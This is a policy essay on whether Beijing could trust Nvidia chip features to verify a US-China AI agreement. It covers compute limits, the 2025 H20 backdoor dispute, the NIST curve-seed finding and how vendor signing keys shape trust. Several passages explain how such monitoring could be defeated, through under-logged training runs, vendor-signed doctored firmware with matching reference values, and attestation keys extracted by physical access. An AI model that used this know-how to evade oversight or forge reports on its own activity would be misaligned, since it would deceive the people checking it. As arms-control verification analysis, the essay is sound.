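# Whether Beijing Could Accept US-Vendor Hardware for Verifying AI Agreements

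## What checking an AI agreement would ask of hardware

The United States and China lead in advanced artificial intelligence, and researchers have proposed that the two governments agree to limit or slow its most dangerous forms. Neither would hold back for long without verification, the process of producing evidence that the other was doing the same. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best of the specialised chips that run advanced AI, so many proposals put part of the checking inside those chips. Beijing has publicly alleged that these chips contain backdoors, hidden functions that give someone other than the owner access to a device or control over it. Whether China could accept them anyway depends a lot on what an agreement would need them to do.

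A simple rule might ban training runs above a set amount of computation unless the developer declares its safety tests, which means reporting the tests and their results to whoever does the checking. A training run is the process, often months long, in which a developer builds a model by passing data through thousands of chips. The rule resembles a more complex one that *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses as an example, under which developers would have to test frontier models for how far they widen access to weapons of mass destruction.

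The amount of computation is the number of arithmetic operations performed, which equals the number of chips times the useful operations each performs per second times the number of seconds. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations and an operator has 30,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together the chips perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and cross the limit after a little more than 96 days.

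An operator who wants to skip the tests has several ways to do it. It could declare a 60-day run, which comes to about 6.2 × 10²⁵ operations and so needs no tests, and then book another 37 days of training as answering customers' questions. It could leave 10,000 of the chips out of the declaration altogether. Or it could do the whole thing in a building nobody knows about. To rule out all of these, the other government has to establish three things:

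1. Declared work is as described. The 60-day run really was that run, and the "customer questions" really were customer questions.
2. Known data centres do no undeclared work. The declared jobs add up to everything the chips there did.
3. No data centres are hidden, and no large scattered collections of chips either.

Baker and colleagues split the first of these in two, because a developer can describe a training run honestly and still fake the test results. They also confine verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, which leaves out universities and small companies. They point out that a government could perfectly verify a limit that does little for safety, which is a separate problem that hardware can't solve.

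The inspected state (the "Prover" in the technical literature) is the government whose data centres are under examination, and the inspecting state (the "Verifier") is the government that wants the evidence. In an agreement between Washington and Beijing, each country plays both roles at once. Each wants to show its own compliance without handing over its models, data or code, but has to assume that the other side may cheat with all the resources of a major government. Refusing to cooperate offers little protection, since, as Baker and colleagues note, the other side could presume that a refusal conceals a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

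### What happens inside the chip

An AI chip is a processor built to do the huge numbers of calculations in AI models in parallel. Its firmware is the low-level software that starts and controls it, and the chip normally accepts only firmware that the vendor has signed. A signature here is a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with a matching public key. The chip also has its own secret key. That key and the chip's start-up circuitry make up the root of trust, on which all the chip's later security claims depend.

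A check using these parts would work roughly as follows. When the chip powers on, its start-up circuitry checks the vendor's signature on the firmware and blocks anything unsigned (secure boot). The firmware then loads and takes a fingerprint of the software the operator wants to run. The chip signs an attestation, a statement of what it is and what software it is running. By checking that signature, the inspecting state learns that a genuine chip of a certain type is running a certain program. If both governments have approved that program and it logs the operations performed, the inspecting state can add up the logged operations from all 30,000 chips and compare the total with the limit.

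Every step of this attestation process requires trusting the vendor. If the start-up circuitry contains a hidden function, or someone has copied the secret key, the attestation looks the same as it would on an uncompromised chip.

A vendor-built feature is any verification function that the company selling the chip designs into the chip or its firmware. Examples include attestation, confidential computing and location verification. Confidential computing lets a program run on data that the machine's operator cannot see. Location verification confirms roughly where a chip is, usually from how fast it answers signals from known places. Remote disablement stops or slows a chip from afar, by command or by withholding a licence it needs. It is a different category because it punishes a violation without producing evidence of one. Baker and colleagues advise caution with any tool that both produces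 evidence of violations and punishes them, and suggest that several parties should have to approve its use.

### Inside the chip, beside it, or with people

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, only one of which relies on features inside the chip. Two use monitoring devices attached outside it, such as a network tap that copies the traffic between chips or a meter that records their power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary national intelligence work.

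Features inside the chip could eventually leave the smallest margin of error because they are closest to the computation. They are also the hardest to trust. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges and warn that states may have to replace insecure chips. Some monitoring devices, by contrast, could be added to chips already in place, which is a large advantage because both countries have spent heavily on existing data centres.

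Inspectors need to check what devices record without exposing secrets, and three tools for this come up often. The first is a hash commitment, a short fingerprint of the inspected state's data that reveals nothing about the content but makes any later change detectable. The second is a mutually trusted chip, a processor that both governments believe does only what its makers claim, on which inspectors can have a chosen piece of the work repeated. The third is a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

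Verification that relies on people needs the least preparation. A whistleblower programme requires no new technology, though its value depends on how many accomplices a cheating government needs and how loyal they are. People also matter most for detecting hidden data centres. Accurate data from chips in a known building reveals nothing about unmonitored chips in a hidden one, unless someone has tracked how many chips exist and where they went.

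Baker and colleagues drew on existing literature and 18 expert interviews, and for every obstacle they identified, they found a solution that engineers could plausibly build. But they acknowledge that many of the technologies don't exist yet or have never faced a serious attack, and that until research makes substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around both the chip features and the monitoring devices.

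### What "accepting" American hardware could mean

The question of whether Beijing could accept such hardware runs together three quite different things.

If Beijing let features in American chips report on data centres in China, it would, as the inspected state, have to believe that they send only the agreed report and don't leak a model, reveal the layout of a military site or respond to a shutdown command. The dispute over Nvidia's H20 chip is about fears of such hidden functions.

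Or Beijing might rely on the same features as evidence about data centres in America. China would then be the inspecting state, and its concern would be whether a chip in Texas under-reports, not whether it spies on its American owner. The vendor is an American company under American law, and a US government that wanted to cheat could try to enlist or compel it. Proof that the chips sold to China are clean would not address this concern, because China never gets to handle the chips in America.

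The least demanding option is for Beijing to tolerate vendor-built features as one layer of verification among several. It could treat the chip's report as weak evidence and still accept the arrangement, since a false report would also have to match the power meters, network taps and informants' accounts. Baker and colleagues design their layers so that each, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, and the others would compensate if it failed. But extra layers only help with bad evidence, and would not remove a hidden off switch from an American chip in a Chinese data centre.

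The chip trade affects which of these matters most. In November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese orders were few because the country was building its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If that continues, American chips will reveal less and less about what China is doing. American data centres will presumably keep using them, so it will matter more whether Beijing could believe what the chips in those data centres report.

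### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

The two governments have not agreed to anything like the example rule, although Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026 and each meeting produced something on AI.

China and the United States agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Washington had issued no parallel statement by the time Asia Society published *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the coming talks. The agreement was still a step forward, since the last official AI dialogue had taken place in May 2024. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called that gap remarkable given the pace of the technology.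 By Asia Society's count, the two countries had reached only one concrete understanding on AI before 2026. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in Lima in 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Chinese and US officials held a first session on AI in September, during the regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments announced a standing dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese text is nearly identical to the American one but keeps the word "AI", as the side-by-side versions in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. In both, the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.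 Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the American text doesn't define "incident". In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Even with those details settled, the channel would carry only what each government chose to send.

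In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026). This is the closest either side has come to the example rule. A rule that requires safety tests needs some shared idea of what a safety test is, and an office in each capital with the power to demand one. Asia Society found no such office in either capital. The American centre that evaluates frontier models works through voluntary arrangements with the companies and cannot block a release, and China has no clearly empowered evaluator.

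Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The official Chinese account, in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but contains no military pledge. Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen noted at the end of the month in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Chip-based checks would do little to verify it, because counting the operations a data centre performs does not show whether an officer approved a strike.

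The published wording from May, September and November contains no verification clause. Neither account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions a session of the dialogue that was due that month. Washington has shown little interest in going further. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in September against any "drift toward global governance", as Stan reported, and in Shenzhen Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). These statements don't strictly exclude an arrangement between two countries to check each other's data centres, since that is not global governance. Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years and to end in a layered set of technical channels and narrow confidence-building measures, not a single arms-control treaty.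 The presidents are next due to meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

The talks have not covered chips. In September the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that export controls on chips for China were not on the agenda, according to the Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", Huxiu, 2026). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those controls again, extending them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, AsiaOne reported.

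## What the backdoor accusations on each side show

The public dispute over backdoors in AI chips began in the summer of 2025 with the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed for China after Washington restricted exports of its better chips in 2023. The US government blocked the H20 too in April 2025, then reversed that decision in July. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* ("After regulator's summons, Nvidia says its chips have no backdoor") cites a Reuters report from that month that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC. Beijing raised the alarm just as a large number of American chips was about to arrive.

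### The H20 dispute in order

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain security risks in the H20 and hand over supporting documents, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The CAC's short statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), says that serious security issues in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It cites calls by US lawmakers for tracking and location features in advanced chips sold abroad, and says American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. The statement doesn't name the experts or describe a flaw.

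A summons is a mild measure that Chinese law doesn't usually treat as a penalty. Nvidia had more reason to worry about a formal cybersecurity review, which the CAC had not opened. The American memory-chip maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after it began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products from their supply chains.

Nvidia denied the allegation the same evening. The next day, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company, according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, traced the piece to a WeChat account belonging to the commentary section of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper. It never ran in the newspaper itself, though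 news outlets around the world attributed it to the paper. Its author, Meng Fanzhe, did not use the byline that the paper reserves for the leadership's consensus views. The commentary was official in a looser sense, and its style suited social media.

Nvidia's longer answer, published on 5 August, was addressed to Washington at least as much as to Beijing. *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and attacks the American policymakers who wanted to require them. It likens a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia did accept optional software that the user controls, such as a phone's "find my phone" function. Verification under a treaty would fall between a kill switch and optional user-controlled software, because the government would have consented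 to the feature but the data centre's operator could not switch it off.

The most detailed Chinese accusation appeared on the weekend of 9–10 August on Yuyuan Tantian, a WeChat account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. Schneider and Zhang's *Mourning for GPT-4o Boyfriends + Beijing Hates the H20?* summarised its claims that the hardware might shut the chip down when a physical condition crossed a threshold, that someone might have altered the bootloader (the firmware that runs first when the chip starts), and that updates to CUDA, the Nvidia software most AI developers depend on, might carry hidden vulnerabilities. The article also said that the H20 was too weak to train models with a trillion parameters and used too much electricity, performing 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt when comparable advanced chips managed 0.5 to 1.0. The Standard's *Chinese state media says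 Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China* reported that the article ended by saying consumers could choose not to buy a chip that was neither green, advanced nor safe.

By then the authorities had been sending Chinese companies notices for several weeks discouraging use of the H20. The wording was strongest for government and national security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A year later Beijing was letting some American chips in again. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries of the more powerful H200 to ByteDance and Tencent, although most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland.

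None of the Chinese statements from that summer, as translated or reported, included a test result, suspicious code or a record of a chip sending data it shouldn't. The CAC's statement cited no technical evidence, and Yuyuan Tantian described backdoors that the H20 could have. Even the experts in Ma (2025), *Zero tolerance for chips with security risks*, an article in the state-run *China Daily* that supported the summons, spoke of risks "if validated". The CAC does not appear to have published a finding on the H20 or cleared the chip since then.

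### How American proposals became evidence

Both grounds the CAC gave came from the United States. Geopolitechs described this as the most interesting part of the affair and said it set the case apart from earlier Chinese actions against American chip firms.

The CAC had plenty of American proposals to draw on. In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton had proposed a bill that would require location verification in export-controlled AI chips. About a week before the summons, the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring new and existing location features to make sure advanced chips were not in "countries of concern". Think tanks had been writing about such features for longer. In one report, the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) urged the US government to speed up research on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are chip functions that help enforce rules about the chip's use, and presented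 them as a way to advance AI safety and governance. It is not known whether the CAC had this report in mind, but it is an example of American experts explaining what chips could be made to do.

In *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, a guest commentary for the state outlet CGTN, Durdu (2025) combined the H20 allegations and Cotton's bill into a single argument. The two are easy to connect. A researcher who writes that location checks would need little new engineering wants to show that verification is affordable, but a security official in Beijing can read the same sentence as an admission of what Nvidia can already do.

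Evidence that a feature could be built doesn't show that it is already there. Expert opinion about feasibility is still useful to a buyer, because a chip that accepts new firmware from its vendor can gain functions after the sale. In December 2025, *Nvidia (NVDA.US) plans to introduce chip “location tracking” technology*, from the investor news service Zhitong Finance, lent some support to the CAC's word "mature". It cited people familiar with the matter as saying that Nvidia had built software to verify which country a chip was running in, and had shown it internally. Customers would install it by choice. The report makes the tracking claim more plausible as engineering, but it doesn't show that H20s sold in China contained a tracker.

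The proposals that alarmed Beijing were mostly meant to enforce export controls that keep chips away from China. Researchers who want to use the same functions for mutual verification now face the suspicion those proposals caused. They can hardly stop publishing, since neither government would adopt a mechanism that outsiders had never examined. But anyone can cite their feasibility studies to argue that the capability exists and that Washington means to use it.

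### How strong the accusations are

The demonstrated cases mostly concern the US government, and none of them involves a hidden function in the design of an AI chip.

The clearest case is Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator used in encryption. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, developed it in the early 2000s, and the US standards body NIST adopted it in 2007. Anyone who knew a secret relation between two of its constants could predict its output and so read messages that relied on it. Cryptography Engineering's *The strange story of “Extended Random”* recounts how it went into important commercial products. The Clipper chip of 1993 differs because the government announced that the chip would give officials access to encrypted communications. NVIDIA and CNAS disagree about how much governance a chip should contain, but both cite Clipper as a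 warning. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked also showed that the NSA intercepted American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and planted surveillance tools in it.

On 13 August 2025, two weeks after the summons, Reuters reported that US officials had secretly placed tracking devices with some high-end chips to catch smugglers. Schneider and Zhang concluded that China's security services had been "onto something", which is partly right. The episode shows that Washington was willing to track chips covertly, but because officials added the devices themselves, it provides little evidence about whether Nvidia designed its products to help.

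A larger group of accusations is technically possible but unproven, including location reporting, a hidden shutdown function and malicious updates. These would all use parts that modern AI chips already have, such as vendor-signed firmware.

The claim that the H20 as sold contains a backdoor is only an assertion. Much of the public US case against Chinese hardware is also assertion. In 2022, the US government barred new Huawei and ZTE network equipment from the American market on national security grounds without publishing proof that it contained a backdoor.

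Demanding courtroom proof from either side would be a mistake. Cryptography Engineering, a blog by a cryptographer who has studied the NSA's methods, argues that backdoor claims are almost never proved absolutely, because an innocent explanation usually fits the facts and investigators have to look for patterns of unlikely coincidences. The CAC did not offer such a pattern for the H20, but Beijing does have a record of how the American government has behaved with other products, and that is a fair reason to want more than a company's word.

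### The curves nobody could explain

A case from cryptography shows what happens when a product is probably sound but nobody can say where part of it came from. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures that became some of the most widely used in the world. The NSA had supplied the curves' "seed" numbers without explaining or justifying them, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026).

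The main type of elliptic curve in the standard is the set of solutions to y² = x³ + ax + b, in arithmetic where numbers wrap around at a large prime. Signatures are safe as long as nobody can work backwards from a public point on the curve to the secret number that produced it. On certain weak curves, working backwards is easy. If the NSA had known of a class of weak curves unknown to anyone else, it might have chosen b so that the standard included one.

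The standard guarded against this by requiring whoever generated a curve to start from a seed, run it through the hash function SHA-1, and derive b from the result. Since nobody can run SHA-1 backwards, nobody could choose b first and then find a seed to match. But someone could still try enormous numbers of seeds and keep one that produced a weak curve, so it mattered where the seeds came from.

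In October 2026 Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, traced NIST's elliptic curve seeds to drand48, an ordinary random number generator included with many operating systems. Someone had started it from the computer's clock and tried each run of 20 bytes as a seed until one gave a valid curve. This disproved the accepted story that Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had hashed a joke sentence along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, relates that Solinas had forgotten the exact words by the time he tried to reconstruct the seeds, and that he died in 2023.

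In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) describes how he checked the answer, for which he had offered a reward three years earlier. He wrote his own version of the procedure, which produces the seed of the popular P-256 curve on the 1,842nd attempt when set to 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. The seed is a 20-byte number, which has more than 10⁴⁸ possible values, so the match cannot be luck.

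He then worked out how many choices the NSA would have had if it had tried to cheat. If it could pick any second in 1997 or 1998 and any of the first 16 suitable curves that followed, it would have had about a billion choices (63 million seconds times 16), or about 2³⁰. The new finding rules out an attack that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange described in 2017, because that attack would have needed around 2⁷⁰ choices, roughly a trillion times as many.

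The procedure yields about twice as many valid seeds as the NSA published, and nobody yet knows why the agency dropped the rest. Valsorda could accept this because his allowance of 16 candidates generously covers it. He settled the matter by calculating an upper limit on how much freedom anyone could have had, which he could do without knowing the full history.

Specialists had never been very worried. Koblitz and Menezes (2015), in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma*, argued that it was implausible for the NSA to have exploited a weakness that then went undiscovered through more than 15 years of public research. The suspicion persisted, and Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, called it "not without reason" because the NSA had put a backdoor in Dual_EC_DRBG. Valsorda thinks the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography. He now recommends the NIST curves over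 their best-known rival, Curve25519, and notes that the answer has come when both are about to give way to newer methods that can withstand quantum computers.

Clearing a handful of 20-byte numbers of suspicion took 26 years, and a note kept on file in 1997 would have been enough. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors, a large body of firmware and secret keys that the vendor generates in the factory. If Nvidia or its successors want foreign governments to rely on a verification function, it would help to record how they generated every constant and key while the people who did it still remember, and to use procedures that leave little room for choice. Such records would prove less about a chip than about the published numbers, because anyone with a laptop can rerun drand48 and compare its output with those numbers, but no similar test exists for finished silicon.

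### Was the alarm about security at all?

Many observers suspect that Beijing's complaint was really about trade. The summons came days after US–China trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington lifted its ban on the H20 (Chen, 2025, *For Nvidia*). American officials had boasted that the H20 was only a fourth-rank product and that selling it would hold back Huawei, which makes the leading Chinese alternative. According to headlines in a Hoover Institution press digest, the *Financial Times* reported in August that China had turned against the chip after "insulting" remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, and *Nikkei Asia* reported that Chinese cities were aiming to supply 70% of their own AI chips. The Yuyuan Tantian article is also consistent with a trade motive, since the chip's electricity use is unrelated to backdoors but could persuade buyers to choose another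 product. Asia Times reported that Chinese pundits were soon suggesting that similar probes could reach other American-made chips.

Security scares have served commercial interests before. Koblitz and Menezes recall that when NIST proposed a signature method from the NSA in the early 1990s, supporters of the competing RSA method claimed that the NSA had put a back door in its method. RSA was patented and expensive to license.

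Schneider and Zhang think different parts of the Chinese government wanted different things. The security services distrust foreign technology on principle and had just seen Congress take up a tracking bill. Officials in charge of industrial policy could use the scare to push large buyers towards Huawei, or to bargain down Nvidia's prices. Diplomats could use it to argue that China owed nothing for the return of the H20. With so many agencies and outlets involved, someone above any single ministry must have agreed to the campaign.

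This seems right, and some evidence suggests the security motive was more than a pretext. In July, before the CAC acted, the Ministry of State Security had warned the public about backdoors in foreign chips and recommended Chinese hardware for sensitive posts. The notices to companies were firmest about government and security work, whereas a campaign purely for Huawei's benefit would have pressed hardest on the big commercial buyers, who account for the sales. The H200 deliveries of 2026 can be read either way. A government certain that Nvidia's chips contained an off switch would be unlikely to admit them, but one that was merely unsure might let in a limited number for private companies, case by case, as Beijing did.

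For a verification agreement, the mixture of motives matters more than which one came first. If the alarm were only a bargaining tool, Beijing could drop it in exchange for something else without Nvidia having to prove anything, whereas no tariff cut would resolve a concern that was only about security. Because the motives are mixed, a proposal would probably have to satisfy security officials on technical grounds and also give the trade and industry ministries a reason not to object. Beijing has also told its own companies to avoid an Nvidia chip for government work, so it would need to explain publicly why functions from the same company are now allowed to send reports from Chinese data centres.

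### Five separate fears

"Backdoor" covers several dangers that call for different remedies. The accusations and the cases behind them contain at least five.

1. **Disclosure of location.** The chip, or something attached to it, reveals where it is. This was the first of the CAC's grounds, and the American trackers make it the best supported of the five. A location is a small piece of information, but it could give away a military site or a data centre that China had lawfully kept quiet.
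2. **Theft of data.** The chip copies what it processes and sends it out. The Ministry of State Security's warning described foreign devices that collect chosen data on a remote signal and transmit it. In an AI data centre the prize would be the model itself, along with the training methods and whatever the customers typed.
3. **Remote disablement.** Someone in America stops the chips, perhaps in the middle of a crisis. Yuyuan Tantian's version is awkward for defenders because a shutdown that depends on a physical threshold might need no incoming message.
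4. **False certificates.** The chip signs an attestation that isn't true, for instance because Washington has a copy of its secret key. The Chinese complaints about the H20 dwell on the dangers to a buyer, and this one threatens the inspecting state instead. Dual_EC_DRBG is the nearest precedent, in that its output looked fine to everybody who lacked the secret.
5. **A harmful future update.** The chip is clean on the day that inspectors examine it, and the vendor later sends firmware that makes any of the other four possible. Yuyuan Tantian raised this about CUDA, and it is the reason that a one-time inspection cannot settle the matter.

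A measure that addresses one fear may be useless against another. Cutting a data centre off from outside networks would make it much harder to steal a model or send a shutdown command, but it would not affect a threshold already set in the hardware or protect China from a forged report from an American data centre.

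## How the vendor's signing keys decide who must be trusted

Whoever controls a chip's signing keys could forge its reports, send it harmful updates and carry out some kinds of remote shutdown. Nvidia's documentation shows that the company controls these keys at almost every step on its own chips.

### The attestation chain on an Nvidia chip

Nvidia's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how attestation works on the H100, the company's first chip with full confidential computing. The H20 can use the same functions with the firmware version listed in Nvidia's *Trusted Computing Solutions Release Notes*.

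At the factory, Nvidia burns a secret number, the identity key, into fuses on each chip. It keeps the matching public key and issues a certificate, a signed statement that the chip with this key is a genuine Nvidia product. Nertney writes that Nvidia destroys every other copy of the secret key during manufacturing. On the newer Blackwell chips, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, no software or firmware can read the key either. Outsiders have to trust that the copies are destroyed, but even if they are, Nvidia still holds the master key that signs the certificates. Under government orders, it could generate a new identity key on an ordinary computer and certify it as belonging to a chip that doesn't exist.

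When a chip powers on, secure boot runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, which also writes all of it. Several generations ago, Nvidia began encrypting the firmware to make it harder for attackers to find weaknesses in it, but this also makes it harder for foreign inspectors to examine. Once running, the firmware takes measurements, which are fingerprints of the code and important settings. Trust in this step depends on Nvidia's firmware-signing key. If compelled, Nvidia could use this key to sign a version that leaks data or undercounts operations, and any chip on which the operator installed that version would accept it.

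To get a report, the inspecting state sends the chip a random number, which the reply must include so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The chip makes a fresh signing key each time it fully resets, certifies that key with its identity key, and signs the measurements together with the random number. Signing a report therefore requires a secret inside a machine that the operator owns. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) explains that anyone who extracts this secret can forge reports, whereas checking a firmware signature requires only a public key in the chip that nobody can overwrite.

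The inspecting state then checks the report. The checks listed in Nvidia's *GPU Claims* include whether the certificates belong to Nvidia's own system, whether they have expired or been revoked, and whether the measurements match the reference values, the fingerprints that an unaltered chip should produce. Nvidia generates those values when it builds each release, then signs and hosts them. A compelled vendor could therefore sign doctored firmware and publish matching reference values, and the report would pass every check.

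The check also gives Nvidia information. Its online service collects each chip's unique identity and the user's IP address, which often reveals a rough location. A Chinese data centre that used the service to prove compliance would be telling an American company roughly where its chips were. Nvidia can also decide who gets to check. It announced that from 15 August 2025 users would need an account and an access key, and that it would slow requests from anyone without one.

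The H100's confidential mode works only alongside a main processor that has its own protections. That processor usually comes from Intel or AMD, which are also American companies with their own keys. Nvidia both certifies its network chips and supplies their reference values, as it does for its AI chips, according to Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

Timing is also a problem, because Nvidia describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. That suits a customer who wants to check a machine before uploading a secret model, but under the example rule, the approved firmware must stay in place through a training run of 60 or 96 days. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to check this, such as demanding reports at random moments or building in a counter that shows whether anyone has swapped the firmware.

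### What Washington could order a vendor to do

American law gives the government firmer powers to stop a vendor from doing something than to make it build something.

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence for exports of software and technology as well as goods. It blocked the H20 by requiring a licence, and it could block firmware updates the same way. It can also attach conditions to the licences it grants. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president prohibit dealings with foreign companies after declaring a national emergency over a foreign threat. Those dealings could include checking certificates for a Chinese customer.

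The main law for spying is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. A special court that sits in secret can approve surveillance of a particular target and order a company to provide the necessary technical help without telling anyone. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, covers foreigners abroad and needs no individual court order. It lets the attorney general and the director of national intelligence direct an "electronic communication service provider" to assist. In 2024 Congress widened that category to include many other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. Nvidia's online attestation service might fall within it, which would put its records of chip identities and IP addresses within the government's reach. The 2024 version expires after two years unless renewed. It is much less clear whether "assistance" under either part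 of the act could include signing malicious firmware.

The best-known public attempt to force a company to use its signing key came in February 2016, when a federal magistrate judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple would have had to write a weakened version of its operating system and sign it, because the phone would accept only software signed by Apple. The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other powers. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped the matter in March after finding another way into the phone, so no appeals court ruled on it. Meanwhile, a judge in New York had refused a similar request. The act applies only to matters already before a court, so the government could use it more easily in a criminal investigation than to cheat on a treaty.

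The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to fill defence orders before others. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may refuse an order for something it doesn't supply, so the act is poorly suited to demanding a backdoor.

None of these laws plainly authorises Washington to make Nvidia certify false reports about American data centres, but that should give Beijing little comfort, because some orders are secret, Congress can pass new laws, and a company can agree to help. In 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid the security company RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC_DRBG, the compromised random number generator, the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. The only firm protection is a design that makes the vendor unable to certify false reports even if it wants to, and vendors also have reason to want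 such a design.

### American chips in Chinese data centres

With American chips in China, Beijing worries about the vendor and Washington worries about the operator.

Beijing fears that the hardware could be changed by an update, leak information or be shut down. A Chinese operator has some defence against all three because it installs firmware itself, can decline new versions, and can disconnect the building from outside networks. But it can't read the firmware it is running, and declining updates would be harder if the agreement required everyone to use the latest version.

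Washington can largely trust the certificates because an American company issues them. But the chip spends years in a building that the inspected state controls, and physical access can expose its keys. SecurityWeek reported that researchers at Purdue and Georgia Tech had used such access to extract secret keys from protected Intel and AMD systems. They could also use such keys to undermine Nvidia's confidential computing and run AI work with none of its protections. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, writes that an attacker with keys like these can forge attestation reports, and that as of 2026 it is not realistic to wait for a robust hardware fix.

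This is partly a result of what the chips are for. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a trend towards confidential computing that barely slows the machine down, even if that makes it less resistant to physical attack. Customers therefore have to trust whoever houses the hardware. Nertney likewise says the H100 is not meant to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. A bank renting computers from a large cloud company can accept that risk, but in arms control the party housing the hardware is the one under suspicion.

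A cheating operator would gain little from stealing one key. Sakurai points out that the vendor's certificate ties each key to a particular machine, so an inspecting state that kept a list would notice thousands of reports coming from the same one. The operator would have to open a great many servers and keep the staff who did it quiet. A major government could probably manage this, but whistleblowers and visiting inspectors would have some chance of catching such a large operation.

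### American chips in American data centres

If the same chips are in Texas, Beijing has to worry that the vendor and the operator could work together. Suppose the operator trains for 97 days and crosses the limit of 10²⁶ operations, but Nvidia has signed firmware that logs only 60 days' worth of operations. Nobody has to steal a key or open a server. When Beijing sends its random number, it still gets back a report with a valid signature, an unrevoked certificate and measurements that match the published values.

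Baker and colleagues note that people usually gain confidence in a machine by trusting somebody, such as the designer, the manufacturer or the cloud company, but that in a contest between governments all of them might be colluding. Security researchers seldom plan for this. Beijing could have its own experts run the checking software, but they would still be comparing an American company's report with expected values supplied by the same company.

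Neither country can fully rely on vendor-built features when inspecting the other, but China can rely on them less. Beijing would have to physically attack thousands of machines to fake reports from Chinese data centres, while Washington could fake reports from American ones with the help of a few people who have access to Nvidia's keys. An agreement that relied on these features equally in both countries would look reciprocal but favour the United States, and Chinese negotiators would almost certainly notice.

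### Weaknesses that better keys would not cure

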